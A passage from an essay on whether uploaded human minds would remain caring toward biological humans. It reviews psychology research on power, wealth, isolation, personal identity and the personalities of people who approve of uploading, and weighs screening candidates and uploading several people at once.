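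Experiments with real power and real money are less reassuring. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders and let them set their own pay and their followers' pay. Leaders could benefit the group, or they could choose options that paid them more but reduced the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. A second study, of 240 people, tracked leaders' behaviour over time. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

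This weakens the case for making uploads safe by scanning honest people. An honest upload might treat a town well when it first took over the water supply, then treat it steadily worse. The study also found the most corruption among powerful leaders with high baseline testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) suggest that power makes such people more narcissistic, particularly by making them more convinced that they are entitled to special treatment. Engineers could lower an upload's simulated testosterone, but nobody has shown that this would prevent the corruption.

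### Power as a release

Someone who behaves worse with power may not have changed. A selfish man with no authority has few chances to be selfish at other people's expense, and a promotion may give him more. Comparing bosses with their staff would not show whether power changes people, because selfish people may be better at becoming bosses. Experimenters can avoid that problem by choosing leaders at random.

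In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the number of followers a leader had separately from the leader's freedom to divide the money. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles when reasoning about ethical problems, and leaders with more freedom paid themselves more. The first result looks like a change in how leaders think, while the second could simply reflect a greater opportunity to take money. An upload that ran a town's power station would have both many people depending on it and wide freedom to act.

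If power mainly frees people to act on what they already want, it could make kind people kinder. *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) reports three experiments in which powerful people were readier to act. They were more likely to take another card in blackjack and to do something about an annoying electric fan. They were also more likely to act in a dilemma that set their own interests against a group's, whether the action helped the group or harmed it. The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) likewise suggests that power frees people to express themselves, so how they use it may depend on their individual traits.

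The most direct support comes from *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), which combines a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. It looked at moral identity, or how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image. People who felt powerful acted more selfishly if their moral identity was weak and less selfishly if it was strong. On this evidence, the woman who sends money to flood victims might use an upload's powers to send much more.

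This is hard to reconcile with the honest leaders who got worse. Being honest and thinking of oneself as moral are different traits, so perhaps only the second gives any protection. Good character may also affect how people first use power but not how they use it later, and moral identity might have worn away too if the researchers had waited. According to *Interpersonal Power*, much of the experimental work on corruption invites demand effects, and researchers had neglected real power with real incentives. A few studies on each side therefore cannot settle the question.

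Uploads would make a better experiment possible. Someone could start two copies from the same backup, put one in charge of a town's electricity for a year and give the other an ordinary job. They could then remove the first copy from that position and compare how the two treated strangers. If the copy that had held power was still colder than its twin, power had changed it rather than only giving it opportunities. Nobody can do this with living people, because they can't be copied. The experiment would be extremely expensive with early uploads, and the town would have to agree to take part.

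In existing experiments, a leader controls small payments to a few strangers in a game that everyone knows will soon end, whereas an upload might have power over millions of people for centuries. We can't simply multiply the laboratory effect by the length of a reign, because the leader might get used to power and settle down, or might grow so used to obedience that any refusal seemed outrageous. The games also lack a free press, courts and friends who tell leaders when they are behaving badly. An upload that kept these checks would have a better chance of continuing to care about others than one that answered to nobody.

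### Rich and poor

Uploads that own their computers and can copy their own labour might become very rich. Two papers on human behaviour by the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues, *Having less, giving more* (2010) and *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012), suggest that this could make them less generous. In the first, people of lower social class shared more with a stranger. In the second, drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to break traffic laws, and in three of the experiments people of higher status were about twice as likely as others to make the selfish choice. One explanation is that poor people have to rely on one another, so they learn to notice what others feel, while rich people have less need to. If this is right, a self-sufficient upload might notice other people even less than rich people do.

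The findings have not held up well. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, review the later research and list two failed attempts to replicate the 2012 paper. They also point out that a fine for bad driving matters less to someone who can easily pay it, and that the price of a car is a poor measure of its owner's wealth. Most of the more recent studies they cite found that people of higher status were more helpful. In large Dutch surveys, higher-status people gave and volunteered more, and were no more likely to lie, steal or accept bribes.

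Rich people may exaggerate their good deeds in surveys because others expect more of them, and giving €50 is a smaller sacrifice for a millionaire than for a cleaner. Andreoni and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which the households didn't know they were being observed. They chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million, more than 90 times that of the poor ones. Experimenters wearing the mail company's uniform put a letter addressed to someone else in each mailbox. The household could see through the envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, and either a banknote or a transfer card that only Joost could use. Forwarding the letter would take about three minutes.

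In a further test, they wrote to other households and offered €20 for posting an enclosed envelope.

| What the household received | Rich households that posted it | Poor households that posted it |
|---|---|---|
| Joost's letter with a transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Joost's letter with a banknote | 77% | 28% |
| An offer of €20 for posting an envelope | 69% | 60% |

Poor households were more willing to post an envelope for their own benefit than for Joost's, while the reverse was true of rich households. The experimenters checked several alternative explanations. Dishonest postal workers could not explain the gap, because only one of 85 letters that the experimenters posted normally in the same neighbourhoods went missing. When the grandfather's note made clear that Joost was poor, 53% of poor households forwarded the letter, not significantly more than before.

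These results don't show that wealth makes people kind, because the rich households were probably also better educated and of higher social standing, and either could matter. The comparison is more informative about poverty. Poor households became about eight percentage points less likely to forward the letter with each week after payday, while rich households did not change. The people in the poor households were presumably no less kind at the end of the month than at the beginning, but they had more to worry about. An earlier version of the paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, concluded that rich and poor cared equally about others once such pressures were taken into account, and that the rich simply had more money. In the published version, however, a gap of 31 percentage points remained after similar adjustments.

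The poor households may be the better comparison for early uploads, since an upload that struggled to pay for its next hour of computing would always be under the financial pressure those households face near the end of the month. If so, guaranteeing uploads computing time might do more for biological humans than looking for kinder volunteers, since it would remove that pressure from kind and unkind uploads alike.

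A very rich upload is harder to judge. The Dutch millionaires had neighbours, paid taxes and could not have seized Joost's house even if they had wanted it. Forwarding his letter took them three minutes, and someone who would gladly do that for a stranger might still refuse to give up a tenth of their fortune. Some researchers have reported that high earners are less generous where incomes are very unequal, although a later analysis of large samples found no such pattern. Neither result covers a world in which one mind owns a million times what everyone else needs, because no country is that unequal.

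### Long separation

An upload could also lose all contact with biological humans, which might make it indifferent to them or make it miss them. In the short term, people miss company. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) found that 40 volunteers felt lonely and wanted company after ten hours alone. Pictures of people socialising then activated a part of the midbrain that also responded to pictures of food when the volunteers had not eaten.

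Wanting company is a self-interested motive, though, and years of loneliness may make people more self-centred. In *Reciprocal Influences Between Loneliness and Self-Centeredness* (2017), John Cacioppo and two colleagues followed 229 middle-aged and older people in Chicago for about a decade. Those who were lonelier in one year tended to be more self-centred the next, and self-centred people also tended to become lonelier. Loneliness and self-centredness could therefore increase each other in an isolated upload. But the participants were not cut off from other people, and they rated their own self-centredness.

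Most uploads would probably have one another for company, so a closer comparison is a crew that spends months together in a remote place. Researchers have mostly recorded such crews' moods, sleep and quarrels, and have seldom measured how much the crews care about people elsewhere. However, the psychiatrist Nick Kanas and his colleagues surveyed astronauts and ground staff during missions to the Mir and International Space Stations, and found signs that when a crew was tense, its members blamed mission control for not supporting them. A community of uploads under strain might likewise blame the biological humans who ran its power supply, particularly if their replies seemed to take weeks.

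But many astronauts also say seeing the whole Earth from space made them feel closer to humanity. They knew they were going home in a few months, while an upload might have no home to go back to. Nobody has spent a century apart from other people, so we can only guess at the effect.

### Why identity might not matter

Power, wealth and isolation change what people can do and whom they meet. Copying could change something more basic, the belief that people have a special reason to care about their own future. Most people save for old age because it will be their own. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this reason is weaker than it looks.

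His best-known argument is about a man whose brain surgeons divide in two. As Chalmers explains it, each half goes into a different body and continues to work well. Suppose that each half alone would be enough to preserve the man's memories and character. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If only one half survived the operation, most of us would say that the man had survived.
2. If both halves survive, there are two people, $A$ and $B$. The man $M$ can't be identical to both, because if $M = A$ and $M = B$, then $A = B$, and $A$ and $B$ are plainly two people who can go on to live in different towns.
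3. There is no reason to say that he is $A$ and not $B$, or $B$ and not $A$. So he is neither, and strictly speaking he no longer exists.
4. But his relation to $A$ is just as good as it would have been if $B$ had died on the operating table. A second success can hardly turn survival into something as bad as death.
5. So what matters to the man is not whether someone in the future will be identical to him. It is whether someone will have the right psychological links to him, such as his memories, intentions and character.

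Parfit called these links relation R. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one person and several later ones, and parts of it come in degrees. You share most of your intentions with yourself last week, but perhaps very few with yourself at age eight. Parfit thought it might be reasonable to care less about your own distant future because you will have fewer links to it. He also said the argument had made him feel less separate from other people, less concerned about the rest of his own life, and more concerned about theirs.

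Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. The philosopher Mark Johnston replies to Parfit that division is too strange to overturn the way we care about ourselves in ordinary life, where nobody divides. This reply would be much weaker for an upload, which could divide routinely. When Dave's body survives his scan, he has two successors with an equal claim to his memories. Chalmers thinks that people who believe we survive uploading should best treat this as a case of division.

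If an upload accepted Parfit's argument, it would have a reason to care about its copies much as it cared about its own future. That would not help biological humans, as the groups of loyal copies show. The fading of relation R over time might help them more. Suppose, as an illustration, that an upload keeps 97% of its psychological links from one year to the next. After $t$ years, the fraction left is

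$$0.97^t$$

If an upload loses 3% of its remaining psychological connections to its present self each year, about half are left after 23 years and about 5% after a century. If it follows Parfit's argument and cares about its future in proportion to those connections, it discounts that future by 3% a year. It would therefore be less greedy on behalf of its distant future but, as with any such discounting, would also have a weaker selfish reason to prevent disasters.

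Caring less about yourself is not the same as caring more about others. Suppose the upload has £100 that would bring its future self one unit of benefit and a flood victim five. It gives a stranger's benefit a weight $w$ and its future self's benefit a weight $s$, so it gives the money away if

$$5w > s$$

With $w = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the upload keeps the money. If it comes to feel that its future self is a different person and $s$ falls to 0.4, it gives the money away. But an upload with $w = 0$ would keep the money at any $s$ above 0. The first upload could also spend the £100 on itself today. Its present self still has full weight, so if spending the money now would bring it one unit of benefit, that option is worth 1, compared with 0.5 for helping the flood victim and 0.4 for saving the money for its future self. A weak sense of a continuing self could therefore lead an upload to spend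 on itself now as easily as to give to others.

### People who expect to change

Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols tested whether people who feel less connected to their future selves are more generous. In four studies reported in *Selfless giving* (2013), they measured how stable people expected their defining traits, such as beliefs, values and goals, to be, and tried to alter this expectation. People who expected to change more gave more to others. Participants made real decisions about donating to charity in three of the studies and hypothetical choices about sharing with loved ones in the fourth.

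This is roughly what Parfit's argument gives us reason to hope for, and the experimental part suggests that expecting to change can cause people to give. But the gifts were modest, and the participants were thinking about ordinary change in a single life. Bartels and Oleg Urminsky also found evidence for the less attractive possibility in *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), where people who expected to change were more impatient to spend money now. An upload that expected to change might therefore be more willing to give its savings to charity but have less saved.

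Buddhist philosophers have taught for more than two thousand years that the self is an illusion, and some of them offered this as a reason to be less afraid of death and less selfish. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Nina Strohminger and two colleagues tested this idea by questioning Tibetan Buddhist monastics, lay Buddhists from Tibet and Bhutan, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied the continuity of the self more firmly than any other group. The researchers expected them to fear death less and to be more generous.

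Instead, they found that the monastics were significantly more afraid of death than any other group. When asked whether they would give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer, the monastics were also the least willing.

This doesn't show that denying the self makes people selfish. The monastics differed from the other groups in upbringing, training and daily life, and they may have valued extra time for religious practice that they believed would benefit others. The question about giving up life was also hypothetical. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that accepting Parfit's conclusion would be enough to make an upload generous. A monk can defend the doctrine in a debate and still fear his own death. That fear may not depend on the doctrine, and a faithful copy of a human brain would include it.

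The donors and the monastics were also answering different questions. The donors in *Selfless giving* were asked whether their values and goals would last, and someone can expect those to change without denying that they have a self. A small donation is also much easier to make than a gift of months of life. An upload in a hard winter might give away a little computing time because it hardly identified with the mind it would be in fifty years, yet refuse to switch itself off for an hour to keep the town's hospital running.

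An upload who was copied would learn about the self in a way that she could not from an argument or a questionnaire. She could have breakfast with a copy who also remembered her wedding, and then watch that copy make different friends. She might conclude that the line between herself and others had never been very important. Or, like BioDave and DigiDave, the two might discover that they wanted the same house and husband, and each might become more anxious than the original ever was to protect what was hers.

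## Who would choose to be uploaded

Uploads could be more selfish than humanity at large even if uploading changed nobody. Suppose a fifth of people are selfish, and 2% of them volunteer for uploading, compared with 1% of everyone else. A third of the uploads would then be selfish from the start. Someone who compared them with biological humans might conclude that uploading makes people selfish, when selfish people were just more likely to volunteer. To tell the two explanations apart, they would have to compare each upload with the person it came from.

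The bias could also favor altruistic people. Feygin and colleagues point out that the people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project gained no money or medical benefit from it, so they presumably did it out of altruism. The first uploads would have to give up all their privacy, since researchers could read their memories, which might deter anyone who was not public-spirited. But they would get a chance at a kind of immortality, which might attract people who cared about nobody else.

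### The scientist who uploaded himself

Some AI safety researchers worry that a callous person might try to become the first upload to gain superhuman abilities. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) examined whether people with callous or manipulative personalities approve of uploading. They analysed answers from 1,007 English speakers recruited through a website that pays research participants.

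Participants first filled in questionnaires about how easily they felt disgust and about three personality traits: Machiavellianism (a calculating readiness to manipulate others for one's own benefit), psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness) and narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance). They also judged 12 dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five workmen. The more acceptable they found such sacrifices, the higher they scored for utilitarian judgement.

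Participants then read a story set in about 2050. Henry Willington, a neuroscientist, injects himself with tiny machines that copy his brain cells into a computer and replace them one by one. When the machines have finished, his body collapses and he wakes inside the computer. Participants rated his decision on nine items, including how moral it was, whether it made them angry and whether the law should forbid it.

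People who scored higher for Machiavellianism approved of Henry's decision slightly more, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation was 0.15 for psychopathy, about zero for narcissism and 0.26 for utilitarian judgement. The strongest correlation was -0.32, for sexual disgust, which the researchers measured with items such as overhearing strangers having sex. People who were more easily disgusted tended to approve less.

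Laakasuo and colleagues publicly recorded their prediction before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards, but the prediction was about psychopathy. Psychopathy was only weakly linked with approval, and the link stopped being statistically significant when they simplified their model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, and the new model fitted the data better. When they included all three traits together, only Machiavellianism predicted approval. They suggest that psychopaths are too impulsive to care much about a technology that would bring them power only in the long run. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they label the Machiavellianism analysis exploratory.

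Approving of Henry's upload is also different from wanting to be uploaded. None of the nine items asked participants whether they would upload themselves, and the closest asked how appealing they found his decision. Henry also skips the permits required for human experiments because they would take too long to get. Machiavellian participants might have excused that regardless of what he was researching.

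### How different the volunteers might be

We can still ask how much a correlation of 0.18 would matter if approval did determine who volunteered. Suppose that approval and Machiavellianism both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the most approving fraction $p$ of people become uploads. Their average Machiavellianism, in standard deviations above everyone's average, is then

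$$r\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, $z$ is the approval score that all the volunteers exceed, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at that score. For the most approving 10%, $z$ is 1.28 and $\varphi(z)$ is 0.1755, so the average is $0.18 \times 1.755$, or about 0.32. The same method works for the other traits.

| Trait | Correlation with approval | Average among the most approving 10% | Average among the most approving 1% |
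|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 0.32 above | 0.48 above |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 0.26 above | 0.40 above |
| Narcissism | -0.01 | About the same | About the same |
| Utilitarian judgement | 0.26 | 0.46 above | 0.69 above |
| Sexual disgust | -0.32 | 0.56 below | 0.85 below |

A difference of 0.32 standard deviations would be hard to notice in a conversation. About 63% of these volunteers would be more Machiavellian than the average person, compared with 50% of the population. The difference is proportionally larger at the extreme. The most Machiavellian 2% of the population would make up about 4% of the volunteers if a tenth of humanity uploaded, and about 5.5% if only a hundredth did. This might matter little in a population of millions, but it could matter a great deal if the first few uploads gained more power than anyone who came after them.

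The volunteers would differ from other people more in utilitarian judgement than in Machiavellianism. Their uploads might be more willing to cut off a town's electricity if they thought that more minds would benefit. But people who accept sacrificing one person to save five are not always moved by concern for the five. In the same survey, those who accepted such sacrifices also tended to be more Machiavellian and more psychopathic, so some of them may have cared less about the person being sacrificed.

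All these figures depend on treating approval as a decision to upload. The table understates the problem if Machiavellian people are much keener to live forever themselves than to let Henry do so, and overstates it if they would refuse to trust their brains to somebody else's computer.

### Disgust and fear of death

People also approve of uploading for reasons that have little to do with manipulating others. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants from the United States and Finland. Science fiction fans approved of uploading more. People who valued moral purity approved less, as did people with more sexual disgust in both studies that measured it. In one study, participants read about a scientist whose mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and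 the destination made no reliable difference to their approval.

Laakasuo said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) that his team had repeatedly found a link between sexual disgust and attitudes to mind uploading but could not explain it. An upload with little sexual disgust might treat biological humans no differently from anyone else.

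In one of the 2018 studies, people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, although the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for sexual disgust. Wanting to avoid death is self-interested, but plenty of generous people are afraid of dying. If people who fear death were the most likely to volunteer, uploads might be unusually careful to prevent disasters, but also unusually willing to sacrifice others when their own survival was at stake.

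The same paper contains some evidence against the idea that selfish people favour uploading. In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library took a personality test that includes a scale for honesty and humility. People who score high on this scale have little interest in status or in manipulating others for personal gain, so the trait is close to the opposite of Machiavellianism. The visitors' scores on the scale did not predict what they thought of the scientist. This is weak evidence, because a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than a third of the time. In another study, with 268 Americans, skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes did not predict approval either.

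Religion had an effect in the American sample, but in Finland the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for moral values. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) looked at religious belief more closely in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of uploading was 4.58 among people who thought the mind ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, with a correlation of -0.19. Perhaps they expect to leave a legacy and have less need of a digital afterlife.

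The 2023 paper cannot confirm the earlier result about Machiavellianism, because these analyses were exploratory and the participants were the same 1,007 people as in the 2021 survey. The three averages imply an overall approval of about 4.2, slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests that uploading has wide appeal. If much of the public would consider uploading, the uploads might resemble the public fairly closely.

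The participants in the 2021 paper's survey were ordinary people who earned €4 for answering questions and had probably never had to think about uploading. The first volunteers would probably be much less typical. They might come from the small number of enthusiasts who already hope to be uploaded, and the paper recommends repeating the survey among them.

### Choosing the first uploads

At the 2026 memo's price of at least $20,000 an hour, few people could afford to upload themselves, so whoever paid for the computers would probably choose among the volunteers. Feygin and colleagues suggest how to choose, drawing on examples such as the selection of the first American astronauts. Their ideal candidate is between 21 and 65, has long been happy, dislikes conflict, has a record of helping others, and cares more about everyone's welfare than about power.

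Feygin and colleagues would advertise the project worldwide and have applicants fill in a form and write a short essay on why they wanted to be uploaded. Those who passed would take a series of personality tests, made long and tedious to discourage people who were not very interested. The remaining candidates would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. The researchers could watch how they behaved, and the candidates would have time to change their minds.

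Feygin and colleagues would exclude anyone with a conviction for a violent crime or a diagnosis of certain disorders, including antisocial personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They would also exclude the project's own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer. These rules vary in how much they relate to concern for others. Antisocial personality disorder involves a disregard for other people, but someone with bipolar disorder may be very kind. The researchers may be excluding people with bipolar disorder because they fear the illness would be harder to treat in an uploaded mind.

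The tedious tests could also backfire by removing people with only a mild interest in being uploaded and keeping those who want it badly, including anyone who wants it for power. Like docility in ems, a dislike of conflict could make an upload obey cruel orders.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on keeping out the worst candidates. They call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits: the three in Laakasuo's survey and sadism, which is pleasure in other people's suffering. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. They think screening the first people to be uploaded would be crucial, because those uploads could shape everything that followed. A malevolent dictator who could live forever as an upload might never lose power.

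Even a moderately accurate screening test could outweigh the bias among volunteers. If a test had a correlation of 0.5 with true Machiavellianism, and the project accepted only the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants, the same formula as before implies that those accepted would average nearly 0.9 standard deviations below the average applicant. Even if applicants averaged 0.32 above the general public, those accepted would average well below it. This assumes that applicants do not cheat on the test.

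### Fooling the test

The main difficulty is cheating, because most tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever applicant can lie. Althaus and Baumann observe that many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries, often successfully. The most dangerous people may also have no diagnosis or criminal record, because they are patient enough to stay out of trouble. Feygin's exclusions would rule out someone who started bar fights but might miss someone who had quietly ruined colleagues for twenty years. The months of living together would be harder to cheat, though such a person might be pleasant enough to pass.

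The project could ask an applicant's former colleagues and friends, but a manipulative applicant might have charmed or bribed them. Althaus and Baumann hope that brain scans might one day reveal who feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of someone in pain. To develop such a test, researchers would need to scan people they already knew to be malevolent. Most of these people would have a diagnosis, and many would be impulsive criminals, whose brains might differ from those of more careful malevolent people. A scan could also wrongly flag kind people, since some of them stay calm when they see an injury.

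An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such errors. Among 1,000 applicants, 20 are malevolent. A test rejects 18 of them, but also 49 of the other 980. Only about a quarter of the rejected applicants are malevolent, which is unfair to the rest. But only two of the 933 who pass are malevolent, so a project that picked one of them at random would have about a 0.2% chance of picking a malevolent person. If malevolent applicants learned to cheat, so that the test caught only six of the 20, that chance would rise to about 1.5%, not much better than the 2% without any test.

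Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge the objections that governments could falsely label their opponents as psychopaths, and that it may be wrong to reject people who have done no harm for traits they cannot change. They reply that people already accept intrusive checks for very sensitive jobs. Candidates for a top-secret security clearance may have to let investigators interview their neighbours and former spouses, and few jobs would be as sensitive as being the first upload.

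Progress on better tests seems to have been slow. Clare Diane, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why there has been so little research on ways to limit the harm that dangerous people do. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, a forum post from about four years after Althaus and Baumann's paper, argues that this neglect might leave easy gains for the first researchers to try. It adds that companies would have a reason to develop such tests because they could be profitable.

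Even a perfect test of malevolence would miss some dangerous people. A religious believer might be honest and warm, and still think that nobody should be free to disagree with his religion. He would not want to hurt anyone for its own sake, but as a powerful upload he might control what everyone else was allowed to read.

A test also measures applicants before they are uploaded. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as in a unique and extreme situation. No period of living with researchers could reproduce that situation. Even honest leaders got worse with power in the experiments, so a project that chose honest people would have to keep watching them after they were uploaded.

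### Several people at once

Some people who favour uploading would rely less on finding the right person. They would upload more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. They expect that if a few turned out to be malevolent, the others would restrain them together, as people do now. Feygin and colleagues also hope to upload several people from different cultures in the first round, so that each would have company and more of the public would feel at ease with them. They would prefer a team of AI safety researchers, who would understand the danger and could act if one of them went wrong.

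Suppose that 2% of candidates are malevolent and that a project picks ten at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is malevolent is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

A project that uploaded only one person would have just a 2% chance of uploading someone malevolent, but that upload would have nobody to restrain it. In a group of ten, a malevolent upload would usually face nine others who were not malevolent. If the candidates' characters are independent, the chance that six or more of the ten are malevolent is only about one in 80 million. The true chance would be higher if the same lie could get several people past the same test.

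Dearnaley's worry about unequal power applies here too, because the nine could restrain the tenth only if their power stayed roughly equal. The project would therefore need to control who could make copies and how fast each upload ran, which would give whoever held those controls a great deal of power. The uploads would also have to want to protect biological humans. Ten decent people might stop one another from killing anybody but still agree that uploads deserved most of the electricity. Ten uploads would cost at least $200,000 an hour at the memo's prices, so a project with rivals might be tempted to start with one. Even if the project chose its uploads carefully, competition among them could later change the mix again.

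Screening would become harder to defend as uploading became cheaper. Nobody has a right to be the first upload, just as nobody had a right to be the first astronaut. But if uploading became an ordinary way to avoid death, a clinic that turned away a dying man because of his personality score would be leaving him to die for something he might never do. Feygin and colleagues raise the possibility that Earth becomes unlivable for biological humans and uploading is the only way to survive. Most people would then expect a place for everyone, including manipulative or cruel people.
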